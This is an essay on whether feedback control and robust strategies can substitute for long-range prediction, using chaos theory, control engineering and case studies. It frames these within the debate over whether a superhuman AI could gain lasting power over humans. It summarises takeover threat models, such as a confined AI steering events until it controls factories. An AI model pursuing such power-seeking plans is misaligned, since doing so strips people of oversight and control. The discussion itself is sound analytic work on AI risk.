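# Feedback control and robust strategies as substitutes for long-range prediction

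## The claim that steering can replace long-range forecasting

Feedback control means managing a system by watching what it does and correcting it. Thermostats and autopilots work this way. Engineers have a mathematical theory of it, and people who plan under uncertainty, from investors to army officers, use related methods, such as keeping reserves, delaying commitments, and preferring plans that turn out tolerably in many different futures. All of these methods reduce the need for prediction. How much they reduce it matters to the debate about advanced AI, because some writers hold that the world is too chaotic for even a vastly superior intelligence to plan far ahead, and that this limits the power it could gain.

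In principle, a driver could write out the whole journey to work beforehand as a list of movements (wheel straight for nine seconds, forty degrees left, brake) and then follow it with eyes shut. This is an open-loop plan, a sequence of actions fixed in advance and carried out without observing the results. It would need an exact forecast of the wind, the road surface and every other car, and a small error at the start would soon put the car off the road. Drivers actually follow a closed-loop plan, a rule that chooses each action from what they have observed so far. If a gust pushes the car to the left, they turn a little to the right. They don't need to foresee the gust, but they do need to notice the drift in time and know which way the wheel turns the car.

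Steering, in a broad sense, means reaching a goal by repeatedly observing results and making corrections, by keeping resources and options in reserve, or by choosing plans that work in many futures.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A system is chaotic when small errors in our knowledge of it grow exponentially until they are as large as the system's range of behaviour. A chaotic system can follow simple rules that involve no chance. Jeffrey Heninger showed this with a simplified game of pinball in a 2023 essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

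Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. Two balls approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points separated by an angle of at least d/R, measured from the disk's center. Each ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived, so the balls' directions then differ by twice the angle between those points. By the time they cross the gap, they are at least (2L/R) × d = 5d apart.

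Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. Twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², about 244 million, so an initial error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) grows to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre of the next disk may miss it. A bounce or two later, the ball could be almost anywhere on the board.

The divergence rate is the exponential rate at which such errors grow, here the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. (Mathematicians call it the Lyapunov exponent.) The prediction horizon is how far ahead a forecast stays better than a guess from long-run averages, and it follows roughly from the divergence rate:

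prediction horizon ≈ ln(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error) ÷ divergence rate

With a tolerable error of 2 cm and an initial error of one atom, the formula gives 12 bounces. With a launcher accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre, it gives a little under 5. Making the launcher a hundred thousand times more precise therefore adds only about seven bounces. Heninger treats the width of an atom as the smallest possible initial error, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. For something as heavy as a steel ball, the quantum limit is some ten million times smaller, but this would add only about ten bounces.

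The weather behaves similarly. According to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), large simulations of the atmosphere forecast well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Better instruments extend this limit, but only logarithmically.

### The sceptical argument

From here the argument against superhuman strategy runs in four steps:

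1. Lasting power over others needs long-range plans.
2. Long-range plans need long-range prediction.
3. Chaos caps how far ahead any mind can predict.
4. So, past some point, greater intelligence stops paying in strategy.

Chaos defeats long open-loop plans, which are fixed in advance and not corrected along the way. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) recounts a story that circulates among people who worry about AI, in which a confined system makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with the system controlling factories. A chain that long must pass through something chaotic, and the plan fails there however clever the system is.

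The argument goes back to *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, written in 2022 by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, two computer scientists then at Harvard. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other made up entirely of AI. A firm can judge an engineer's work, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, on its merits when it is delivered, but nobody can judge a chief executive's strategy with confidence until the firm has followed it for years. If an AI adviser recommends selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the board can understand the reasoning. A superhuman strategy would be more like a queen sacrifice in chess that only a huge tree of moves and countermoves can justify, and the board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman think such trees are worth little outside games, because too much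 happens in the real world that nobody can foresee. They conclude that an AI engineer would be far more useful than an AI chief executive.

They illustrate the point with a figure that plots the ability needed to forecast as well as possible against the forecast horizon. The skill, data and computation required increase with the horizon until, at some finite distance, the system becomes unpredictable. Beyond that point, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, which needs only modest ability. They label the figure a cartoon, and it contains no measurements, though weather forecasting does roughly follow this pattern.

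Barak and Edelman cite data from the Swedish army's entrance tests, in which doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, the chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. Those chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top tenth of a percent of scorers.

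This is weak support. AI Impacts points out that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is itself hard, so the skill required need not fall with the horizon. The gain from each further increase in intelligence does fall. If firms trade intelligence against charisma when they hire, the Swedish figures would look as they do even if intelligence helped at every level. The scores also all lie within the human range, so they provide little evidence about a mind far outside it.

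Barak and Edelman argued that an AI able to make and carry out plans over years would not have much of an advantage over people with AI tools for shorter tasks. They accepted, for the sake of argument, that someone might build such an AI.

### What Barak has written since

Barak, who now also works on alignment at OpenAI, has not withdrawn the argument but relies on it less in later essays. (Edelman did not co-write those essays, so they don't show Edelman's current view.) In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak takes comfort from the balance of power, because the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its relative strength. North Korea might have ruled the world two hundred years ago with its present arsenal, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak grants that a single superintelligence without rivals would doom humanity if it wanted to destroy us. That is hard to reconcile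 with a low ceiling on strategy, unless such a machine would win by engineering alone, which may be what Barak has in mind.

Later that year, in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), Barak discussed measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR had found that the length of software task the best models complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need, was doubling about every seven months. Barak thought it possible that past some threshold an AI could match any combination of people working for any length of time, since people divide long projects into pieces of a day, a month or a quarter. This observation helps the other side, because if a seven-year project is a series of shorter pieces, each of which can be checked when it is done, finishing it does not require a seven-year forecast.

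By July 2026 the tone had changed further. One of OpenAI's models had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with a chain of reasoning whose summary alone ran to 125 pages. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Barak described it as "clearly a model that can conceive and execute long-term plans". The 2022 essay had allowed for that possibility, and a geometry problem is not a chaotic system, so the example does not bear on the argument about chaos. A remark about games in the same essay is more relevant. Barak writes that a player with a large advantage in intelligence could predict its opponent's strategy, though not the opponent's random choices, and could have strategies that the opponent does not know exist. As a safeguard, Barak proposes that well-meaning actors should hold more computing power than bad ones.

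Barak's remaining doubts are more about models' aims than their abilities. In online discussions, Barak argues that current models basically do the task in the prompt and do not pursue a persistent goal of their own across tasks. Barak would change this view if models behaved in ways that only such a goal could explain.

### The reply: control in place of prediction

Critics of the argument mostly leave the physics alone. They deny that long-range plans need long-range prediction.

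The essayist Gwern Branwen, answering Heninger, argued at length that speed of control, quality of prediction and power of intervention can substitute for one another. On this view, a controller that reacts very fast can manage with poor forecasts and weak interventions, while a slower one needs better forecasts or stronger interventions. For example, the plasma in a fusion reactor is turbulent and would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but fast and fairly simple control systems hold it in place.

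Using Heninger's numbers, suppose a player could nudge the ball between bounces and tolerate an error of up to 2 cm. How precisely the player must know and set the ball's position then depends on how often the player nudges it.

| Bounces between corrections | Precision needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 mm |
| 3 | 0.16 mm |
| 6 | about 0.001 mm |
| 12 | less than the width of an atom |

A player who makes a correction at every bounce needs only a cheap camera and can keep the game going indefinitely, despite never seeing more than one bounce ahead. If the player has the 0.16 mm precision and still corrects at every bounce, no error exceeds 0.8 mm, so the corrections need very little force.

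In real pinball, the player can influence the ball only with two flippers at the bottom of the board. AI Impacts itself reports that expert players get around this limit by catching the ball on a flipper, holding it still, and then shooting it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. Each catch removes the accumulated error, and the ball spends little time among the bumpers, where nobody can predict its path.

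Heninger reads this as confirmation: players avoid the chaos because it limits them, and someone who cannot predict what will happen "cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well". Branwen reads the same facts as a refutation, since the experts do perform consistently well. Branwen is right on that point, because being unable to forecast more than twelve bounces does not limit the score. But Heninger is still partly right, because the experts succeed only on a board that happens to have a ramp and with the goal of scoring points. If they had wanted to keep the ball among the three disks for as long as possible, which is the goal in Heninger's simplified game, flippers would not have been enough. Steering works when the agent has some control over the system and that control is enough to reach its goal.

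Heninger and Johnson concede much of this. AI Impacts' page on the safety arguments says that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, if they adjust their inputs daily as the uncertainty grows. It adds that engineers can sometimes remove a system's chaos or make it irrelevant, and that any planner has a reason to do so because a more predictable world is easier to plan in.

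A later rejoinder replaces "superintelligence" with "humans" in the sceptical argument. The argument then says that chaos is common and plans need prediction, so humans can gain no lasting power by planning. Each step is as plausible as before, yet some humans have clearly gained lasting power this way, and our species has gained a great deal of it over the others. Chaos alone therefore does not prevent planners from gaining lasting power. To defend the conclusion, a sceptic would have to show that humans have already exploited nearly all the regularity in the world that is worth exploiting, and it is hard to see what could show that without also ruling out further human progress.

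Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They point out that someone playing a strong chess program can predict with great confidence who will win, but cannot predict the program's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does. So a failure to describe how a superior opponent would win is no evidence that it would not. This is sound, but it only concerns what an observer can foresee. The chess program wins by searching many moves ahead in a game without noise or hidden information, the kind of setting that Barak and Edelman distinguish from the real world, so the example cannot show that a player could do without the search.

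### If both sides can steer

If the critics are right that power comes from short cycles of acting and checking, Barak and Edelman can reply that extraordinary foresight gives nobody an advantage, because steering doesn't require it. This may be the sceptics' best answer. Barak and Edelman argue that AI tools help most with work that people can check soon after it is done, and that people will have those tools. In their view, the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and humans who have short-term AI to help them and can also observe, correct, stockpile and hedge.

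AI Impacts considers this unlikely. Humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos, so the gap may be smaller than people expect but not close to zero. Substituting speed for foresight is also difficult in the arrangement that Barak and Edelman prefer, where a person makes each strategic decision and evaluates its results, because the cycle can go no faster than that person. People could hand the fast decisions to their tools, but then their safety would depend on the tools reliably doing what they are told. Military writers have argued for decades over how much a faster cycle is worth when the opponent is steering too.

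The dispute therefore depends on quantities that can't be determined from the pinball table. How quickly must a controller respond, and how accurately must it measure, to keep an unstable system under control? How much must it know about the system, and how strong must its interventions be? How far ahead must a planner look if it can revise the plan at every step, a problem that the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen modeled in 2021? How much is lost by keeping reserves, options and robust plans in futures where they turn out to be unnecessary? Do present AI agents get better results when they can observe and correct? And what must still be forecast when the first action is irreversible, or when its results take decades to appear?

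## Feedback: correcting errors instead of predicting them

In the 1920s, the strength of telephone companies' amplifiers drifted over time, so some calls came through too soft and others too loud. In 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, found a remedy that did not require forecasting the drift. Bechhoefer's *Feedback for physicists* (2005), a tutorial on control theory, explains how the remedy works.

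Suppose an amplifier multiplies its input by 10,000, and a circuit takes a hundredth of the output and subtracts it from the input. If the output rises too high, the circuit subtracts more, the input shrinks, and the output comes back down. With this feedback, the circuit multiplies a signal by 10,000 ÷ (1 + 10,000 × 0.01), or 99.0. If the amplifier ages and loses a fifth of its strength, the circuit multiplies the signal by 8,000 ÷ (1 + 8,000 × 0.01), or 98.8. The feedback reduces amplification about a hundredfold, but a 20% loss in the amplifier changes the result by only about 0.2%.

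Engineers describe such a loop by its loop gain L, the amount of correction it applies for each unit of error that remains. Here L is 10,000 × 0.01, or 100. The loop's sensitivity S is the fraction of a disturbance that gets through:

S = 1 / (1 + L)

If a disturbance would push the output 101 units off target, a feedback loop with gain L = 100 corrects 100 units and leaves an error of 1. Mistakes about the system itself shrink by roughly the same factor, so a 20% mistake shifts the result by about 0.2% (20% ÷ 101). An open-loop design makes no corrections, so its L is 0, its sensitivity S is 1, and the same mistake shifts the result by the full 20%.

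Even with a large L, a small error remains, because this kind of loop makes a correction only when there is an error. Designers can remove this error with integral control, in which the correction keeps growing as long as any error lasts. If the loop is stable, the system then settles exactly on its target, whatever the exact strength of its parts.

Feedback is much less tolerant of bad measurements. If a thermostat's thermometer reads two degrees too high, the thermostat will keep the room two degrees too cold, and a higher loop gain will only keep the room closer to that wrong temperature. Bechhoefer shows that S and the corresponding fraction for measurement errors always add up to 1, so a loop that suppresses nearly all disturbances lets nearly all measurement errors through. Feedback therefore moves the need for accuracy from the system to the sensor. This usually helps. In modern versions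 of Black's circuit, for example, the result depends on a pair of resistors, which drift far less than transistors do.

Feedback would be unnecessary if engineers had a perfect model and no disturbances. In practice, they combine it with whatever forecasts they have. For example, an outdoor thermometer lets a building's heating start before the cold gets in, and the feedback loop then corrects the remaining temperature error. Engineers cannot raise the loop gain L without limit, because every loop has some delay, and strong corrections that arrive late make a system oscillate.

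### Holding a chaotic system steady

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that small pushes can control a chaotic system, even though such a system magnifies every error. Until then, physicists had usually thought this impossible. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, which are patterns it would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it, much as a pencil could in principle stand on its point. The system passes close to each of these orbits from time to time. A controller can wait for such a pass and then hold the system there by making small changes to a single adjustable setting.

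The logistic map, a simple model of a population, shows how this works:

x′ = r x (1 − x)

Here x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, x′ is next year's, and r is the growth rate. When r is 3.9, the population fluctuates chaotically. A population at x = 1 − 1/r ≈ 0.744 stays the same from year to year, but this equilibrium is unstable. The slope of the map there is 2 − r = −1.9, so a small deviation changes sign and nearly doubles in size each year.

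Suppose the population is 0.01 above this fixed point. Without a correction, it will be about 0.019 below the point next year. Raising r by a small amount δ raises next year's population by x(1 − x)δ, or about 0.19δ, so the controller sets 0.19δ = 0.019, which gives δ ≈ 0.1. Raising the growth rate from 3.9 to 4.0, an increase of less than 3%, therefore cancels the deviation to first order. A small error remains because the map is curved, and the controller corrects it the following year.

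| Year | Deviation without control | Deviation with control | Change made to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | +0.1 |
| 1 | −0.0194 | −0.0009 | −0.009 |
| 2 | 0.0354 | −0.000007 | −0.00007 |
| 3 | −0.0721 | less than a billionth | almost none |

Forecasting the uncontrolled population is much harder than controlling it. Its divergence rate is about 0.495 per year, so an initial error of one millionth makes the forecast useless after ln(1,000,000) ÷ 0.495, or about 28 years. Control requires predicting only one year ahead, so the measurements can be much less accurate. Even if they are off by up to a thousandth, the population stays within about two thousandths of the fixed point as long as the corrections continue.

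The corrections have to continue. In the online discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, one reader suggested calling chaotic systems "steerable systems", since a weak influence can have a large effect. Another agreed that they can be steered, but only while the intervention is ongoing. This holds for the map. If the controller stops when the deviation is a billionth, the population will be a tenth away from the fixed point about 29 years later. A third reader objected that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it. That is true, but the forecast only has to reach the next correction, as in the pinball game.

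### What the method needs

The controller needs a local model, which for the logistic map consists of three numbers: the position of the fixed point, the slope there, and the effect of changing r. Ott and colleagues point out that experimenters can estimate such numbers from a record of the system's past behaviour, without knowing its equations. Later in 1990 another group did this with a physical system and switched it at will between two orbits. In *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, Dubé and Després (1999) estimate that about 1,500 articles on controlling and synchronising chaotic systems appeared over the following decade.

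The method also requires waiting, because small corrections work only near the target. In Bechhoefer's example with r = 3.8, the controller waits 24 steps for the population to come within 0.02 of the fixed point. Ott and colleagues showed that, in general, the average wait grows as a power of 1/p, where p is the largest correction allowed. The exponent is at least 1, so halving p at least doubles the wait. Someone with a good enough model can shorten the wait by calculating backwards from the target to find a nudge that will bring the system there sooner, but this requires more prediction.

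Noise can also disrupt control. The system stays near its target if random disturbances are always small compared with the corrections allowed, but an occasional large one pushes it away, and the controller has to wait until the system comes near the target again. When Ott and colleagues simulated 1,500 steps of a noisy two-variable map, they saw long quiet stretches with occasional bursts of chaos, which were rarer when there was less noise.

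Small corrections can only hold the system in a state that it could already occupy by itself. To keep the population at 0.6 instead of 0.744, the controller would have to make a large change, lowering r from 3.9 to 2.5. The method is therefore suitable when one of the system's many existing orbits is acceptable.

### Spacecraft and fusion plasma

Engineers were using small corrections to hold spacecraft in an unstable orbit well before 1990. In November 1978 NASA's ISEE-3 probe went into orbit around L1, a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the Sun where the pulls of the two bodies balance. It was the first spacecraft to orbit such a point. Farquhar and Muhonen, who worked on the mission at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, reported that maintaining the orbit's "delicate equilibrium" required repeated small burns.

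Euclid, a more recent European space telescope, needs only small burns to stay in its orbit around L2, the corresponding point on the other side of Earth. *Euclid. I. Overview of the Euclid mission* (2024) reports that deviations from a typical orbit of this kind grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 22 to 23 days, and that an uncorrected spacecraft escapes after about 90 days. With a correction every 28 days, the mission's worst-case budget for staying in orbit is only 7 metres per second of velocity change a year, roughly the speed of a cyclist. An error grows by a factor of about 3.5 between corrections, compared with more than 50 over 90 days. Correcting more often would save fuel, but each correction takes about six hours away from the telescope's survey.

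The calculation behind these burns resembles the one for the logistic map. *Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors* (2026) describes a classical approach in which engineers use a linear approximation of the dynamics to cancel only the unstable part of the deviation, because the rest does not grow.

The instability later allowed small burns to send ISEE-3 somewhere else, and in 1982 NASA agreed to redirect it to a comet. According to NASA's *ISEE-3/ICE* page, the probe flew past the Moon five times, the last time at a height of about 120 kilometres, and passed within 7,862 kilometres of Comet Giacobini-Zinner in September 1985. The transfer took fifteen burns, only four of which the team had planned. It relied on prediction as well as feedback. Gravity is well understood and little else disturbs a spacecraft's path, so planners could calculate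 a route through the flybys many months ahead and use the burns to correct small errors.

Fusion plasma, Branwen's example of fast control, needs much faster correction. A tokamak confines the plasma in a ring with magnetic fields, and the tall, narrow shapes that perform best are unstable. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that they had trained a neural network in a simulator and then used it to control a real tokamak. The network adjusted the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and, in one experiment, kept two plasmas in the chamber at once.

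In 2024, a group led from Princeton added a short forecast to feedback control. Their controller ran on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego and estimated the risk of a "tearing" instability, which can end a fusion experiment. It did this up to 300 milliseconds ahead, a long time for a plasma, and adjusted the heating and the shape of the plasma to avoid the instability. A tear is hard to undo once it has formed, so a controller that only reacted to tears would often be too late.

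### Von Neumann and the weather

People hoped to control unpredictable systems before chaos theory existed. In *Birds and Frogs* (2009), the physicist Freeman Dyson recalled a lecture that the mathematician John von Neumann gave around 1950 about using computers to study the weather. Von Neumann said the computers would divide the atmosphere into stable and unstable regions: "Stable regions we can predict. Unstable regions we can control." Aircraft carrying smoke generators would warm or cool the air where a small change would have the most effect. They could stop a hurricane, for instance, by cooling a patch of air before it rose and formed a vortex. Von Neumann expected weather control to be routine in the 1960s.

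A series of small pushes, each based on a fresh measurement, can hold a chaotic system steady, as the logistic map shows. Dyson thought von Neumann was wrong because he did not know about chaos. Dyson argued that a small push usually moves a chaotic system into another motion that is equally chaotic and unpredictable, which is right about a single push. Dubé and Després quote an earlier version of this argument and reply that von Neumann's dream became reality in 1990.

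Waiting for a chaotic system to drift close to a desired state works only for small systems. The logistic map has one variable, so it soon comes close to its fixed point. If a system had to come within a tenth of its range in each of ten independent directions, this would happen about once in ten billion steps, and the atmosphere has vastly more than ten. A controller would therefore have to push the weather towards the desired pattern, which would require forecasting the effect of each push. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann wrote that the main difficulty with large interventions, such as darkening the polar ice, lay in predicting their effects in detail, though he thought science was "rapidly approaching" the necessary level.

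A more basic problem with attempts to weaken real storms was that researchers could not tell their own effect from what the storm would have done anyway, so they could not use the results to adjust their method. Between 1961 and 1971, American aircraft dropped silver iodide into four hurricanes on eight days, most of them under Project Stormfury. The researchers hoped to freeze supercooled water in the clouds so that a new, wider ring of storms would form around the eye and the winds would slacken. The winds fell by 10 to 30% on four of the days. Later observations showed that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for seeding to work, and that they often form a new ring and weaken without it.

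Computer simulations avoid this difficulty because researchers can run the same storm with and without the intervention. In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun proposed the control simulation experiment, in which one run of a model stands in for the real weather and the controller receives only imperfect measurements of it. The controller uses these measurements to make a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, then designs a small nudge based on the difference between the forecasts with the best and worst outcomes.

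Miyoshi and Sun tried this on a three-variable model by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. The model's state traces a path shaped like a butterfly's wings and switches between them unpredictably, and they tried to keep it on one wing. They got their best results with forecasts 300 steps long and nudges of 0.05 units, in a system whose variables range over tens of units. The method failed with forecasts of fewer than 200 steps. Control therefore still depended on a forecast, though one far shorter than the period over which the controller could keep the system on one wing.

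Later work has reduced that dependence somewhat. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) describes a method that uses the whole set of forecasts instead of just two. It needed smaller nudges than Miyoshi and Sun's method at the same forecast length. It also worked with shorter forecasts, provided that the controller put little weight on keeping its nudges small. Other studies, including *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method to explore optimal extreme weather modification* (2024), have moved on to a larger model, also by Lorenz, in which a ring of variables imitates the weather around a circle of latitude.

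These are still toy models. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) reported that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had published such an experiment with a realistic simulation of the atmosphere. Their search for small disturbances that would change a tropical cyclone through chaos did not succeed reliably, even in "perfect model" experiments, where the planner's model and the simulated world are the same. A better search might find some, but anyone who tried them on a real cyclone would have an imperfect model, patchy measurements and only one storm to test them on.

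## How delay and instability limit any controller

A feedback loop that suppresses slow disturbances usually makes some faster ones worse. The formula for sensitivity, S = 1/(1 + L), shows why. If a disturbance rises and falls in a regular wave and each correction arrives half a cycle late, the correction pushes in the same direction as the disturbance, and L is negative. If L is −0.5, S is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2, so the loop doubles the disturbance.

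L and S therefore vary with frequency. In 1945 Hendrik Bode, who like Black worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a law that links the values of S at all frequencies. Take the logarithm of S, which is negative where the loop reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and add it up over every frequency. If everything in the loop is stable, the total is zero. If the system would run away without control, the total is positive:

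∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (p₁ + p₂ + …), with ω running from 0 to infinity

Here ω is the frequency in radians per second (a full cycle is 2π radians), and p₁, p₂ and so on are the rates at which the system's unstable motions grow, which engineers call unstable poles. A system with only one unstable motion has a single p, its divergence rate.

Gunter Stein (2003), a former chief scientist at Honeywell, compares control design to digging ditches. The digger can move dirt but never get rid of it, and an unstable system comes with extra dirt. Other engineers compare control design to a waterbed, which rises in one place when pushed down in another.

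For example, suppose a loop around a stable system cuts disturbances tenfold at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second. This adds −ln 10, or about −2.3, to the total, so amplification at higher frequencies must add 2.3. If the amplification is spread evenly between 1 and 10 radians per second, the loop amplifies disturbances there by 29%. If it is limited to the range from 1 to 2, the loop amplifies them tenfold. For an unstable system with p = 1, amplification must add a further π, which raises these figures to 83% over the wide range and about 230-fold over the narrow one.

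### Why bandwidth matters

Nearly all the amplification has to fit below a frequency that Stein calls the available bandwidth. Above it, structures bend, valves lag and computers sample too slowly, so engineers can ensure only that the loop's response dies away. Spreading the amplification over an infinite range of frequencies would make it negligible at each one, but Stein points out that the loop would then have to respond in a precise way at all of them, which no physical loop does. The available bandwidth depends on the hardware, so a better control algorithm cannot raise it.

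The full version of Bode's formula has one more term, which disappears only if the loop's response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (Muramatsu, 2025) analyses a design that can use this term to suppress disturbances that nearly repeat, like the vibration of a rotating machine, without amplifying anything else. This works only if the system itself is stable and the loop's response never lags by more than a quarter of a cycle at any frequency the controller can handle. Stein's objection therefore still applies wherever the hardware cannot behave that precisely over such a wide range.

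### Balancing a stick

Delay has a similar effect to limited bandwidth, and anyone can feel it by balancing a stick on their palm. A long stick is fairly easy to balance, a short one is hard, and a pencil is impossible. In *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, Leong and Doyle (2016) derive a limit that applies however the brain balances the stick.

A stick that is much lighter than the arm has a divergence rate of about

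p = √(g/l)

where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s², and l is the stick's effective length, two thirds of its real length. Leong and Doyle put the delay between seeing the stick move and moving the hand at about 0.3 seconds, most of it in the visual system. They prove that, if the delay is t, there is some frequency at which errors in what the person sees produce movements of the stick at least e^(pt) times as large.

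To stabilise the stick, the loop must respond at full strength to a motion that grows at exactly the rate p. But the controller's measurements are t seconds old, and such a motion was smaller then by a factor of e^(pt), so the rest of the loop has to make up that factor. A theorem about complex functions completes the proof by showing that the loop must amplify some steady oscillation by at least e^(pt).

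| Effective length | Divergence rate p (per second) | Least peak amplification, 0.2 s delay | 0.3 s delay | 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 50 cm | 4.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 9.1 |
| 25 cm | 6.3 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 23 |
| 10 cm | 9.9 | 7.2 | 19.5 | 140 |

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a 1 mm error in what the eye sees can move the long stick by 2.6 mm and the short one by almost 20 mm.

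The model simplifies the task by letting the stick fall in only one direction, lumping all delays into one, and using linear equations, which are accurate only while the stick is nearly upright. It also assumes that the person looks at a point no lower than the effective length. A lower point may hardly move while the stick is tipping over, which adds a factor to the bound. For a stick with an effective length of 1 m, looking at a height of 50 cm multiplies the least amplification by 5.8, to about 15. That makes the stick as hard to balance as a 12 cm stick watched at or above its effective length. Leong and Doyle suggest trying this with an extendable pointer and a cap that hides the tip.

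The factor e^(pt) is how much an error grows during the delay t. A controller must in effect predict t seconds ahead, and no further, because its response to what it sees now reaches the stick t seconds later. Suppose a person can see the stick's position to within 1 mm and can tolerate an error of 2 cm. By the formula used for pinball, the prediction horizon is ln(20) ÷ p, which is 0.96 seconds for the 1 m stick and 0.30 seconds for the 10 cm stick. A delay of a third of a second is well within the first horizon but slightly longer than the second. The same reasoning applies when the delay is a year of legislation, though the forecast must then reach a year ahead.

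### The X-29

The X-29 was an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. An aircraft is unstable in pitch if its lift acts in front of its centre of gravity, because any rise of the nose then increases the lift and pushes the nose up further. Designers sometimes choose instability because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down, which wastes lift and adds weight. The X-29's designers wanted slight instability at supersonic speeds, but the lift acts further forward at lower speeds, where the aircraft had an unstable pole as large as 6 radians per second, enough to double deviations about every 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

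The aircraft's motion sensors worked well up to 120 radians per second and its hydraulic actuators up to about 70. But the fuselage began to bend at around 40, and the flight computers, which sampled 80 times a second, were reliable only up to 30 or 40. The available bandwidth was therefore about 40 radians per second.

Stein calculates the best possible result without designing a controller at all. The engineers wanted good control up to 3 radians per second. Suppose the sensitivity rises in proportion to frequency up to that point and then stays level up to 40, which spreads the amplification as thinly as possible. Bode's integral then fixes the level:

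least amplification = e^((πp + 3) ÷ 40) = e^((18.8 + 3) ÷ 40) ≈ 1.7

A loop with this much amplification is close to oscillating. Military standards required a phase margin of 45 degrees, meaning the loop had to stay stable even if its corrections arrived another eighth of a cycle late. Stein found that the X-29 could reach only about 35 degrees. By the same formula, meeting the standard would have taken roughly twice the available bandwidth.

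Several design teams looked for an acceptable controller with the most modern software of the time, and none found one. They did not agree that the limit was real until late in the project, after heated arguments. The X-29 flew because the authorities relaxed the standard for it, and it completed 374 test flights without incident. In-flight measurements closely matched the curve that Stein had derived from Bode's integral, so the engineers had come close to the best this hardware allowed, and a far more intelligent designer would have met the same limit.

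An unstable aircraft also depends on its controller at every moment. In Stein's words, "if the controller fails, you eject or you die". Even very good electronics failed about once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours of operation, so the X-29 carried three digital control channels, of which two could outvote a faulty third. It also had three simpler analogue channels in reserve, because voting would not have protected against a design mistake shared by all the digital channels.

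### When the actuators reach their limits

Bode's integral assumes that the actuators can push as hard and as fast as the controller commands. Stein stresses that real actuators cannot, and that a controller can therefore stabilize an unstable system only locally, bringing it back from small deviations but not from large ones.

Suppose a deviation x grows at a rate of p × x, and the actuators can reduce it by at most U per second. If x is larger than U ÷ p, it keeps growing even at full correction. With p = 6 and actuators that can turn the nose by 12 degrees per second (a figure chosen for illustration), no controller can recover from a deviation larger than 2 degrees. If the response comes 0.1 seconds late, the deviation first grows by a factor of 1.8, so the controller can recover only from deviations below about 1.1 degrees.

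Limits on how fast an actuator can move have a similar effect. Stein simulated an X-29 controller with such limits and gave it increasingly large commands. It handled the small ones, though with a large overshoot. Once the actuators were moving at full speed, a very slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge. The loop worked almost normally up to that point, so there was little warning.

In February 1989 a prototype of the Gripen, a Swedish fighter, crashed on landing in one of its first test flights. Its control laws had produced growing oscillations when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, although the hardware worked and the Gripen diverged only about half as fast as the X-29. Engineers rewrote the control laws, but a Gripen crashed again for similar reasons in August 1993, before a second redesign succeeded. Stein notes that such rewriting has limited benefit. A controller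 that drives its actuators less hard has in effect a lower bandwidth, and Bode's integral then makes the aircraft more sensitive to disturbances.

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was unstable at low power, because more steam in its cooling tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. The rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat, but the hardware did not enforce them. While preparing an electrical test, the operators let the power fall to 30 megawatts, then raised it to 200 by withdrawing control rods. That left six to eight rods in the core, although the rules required at least 30. They also switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically.

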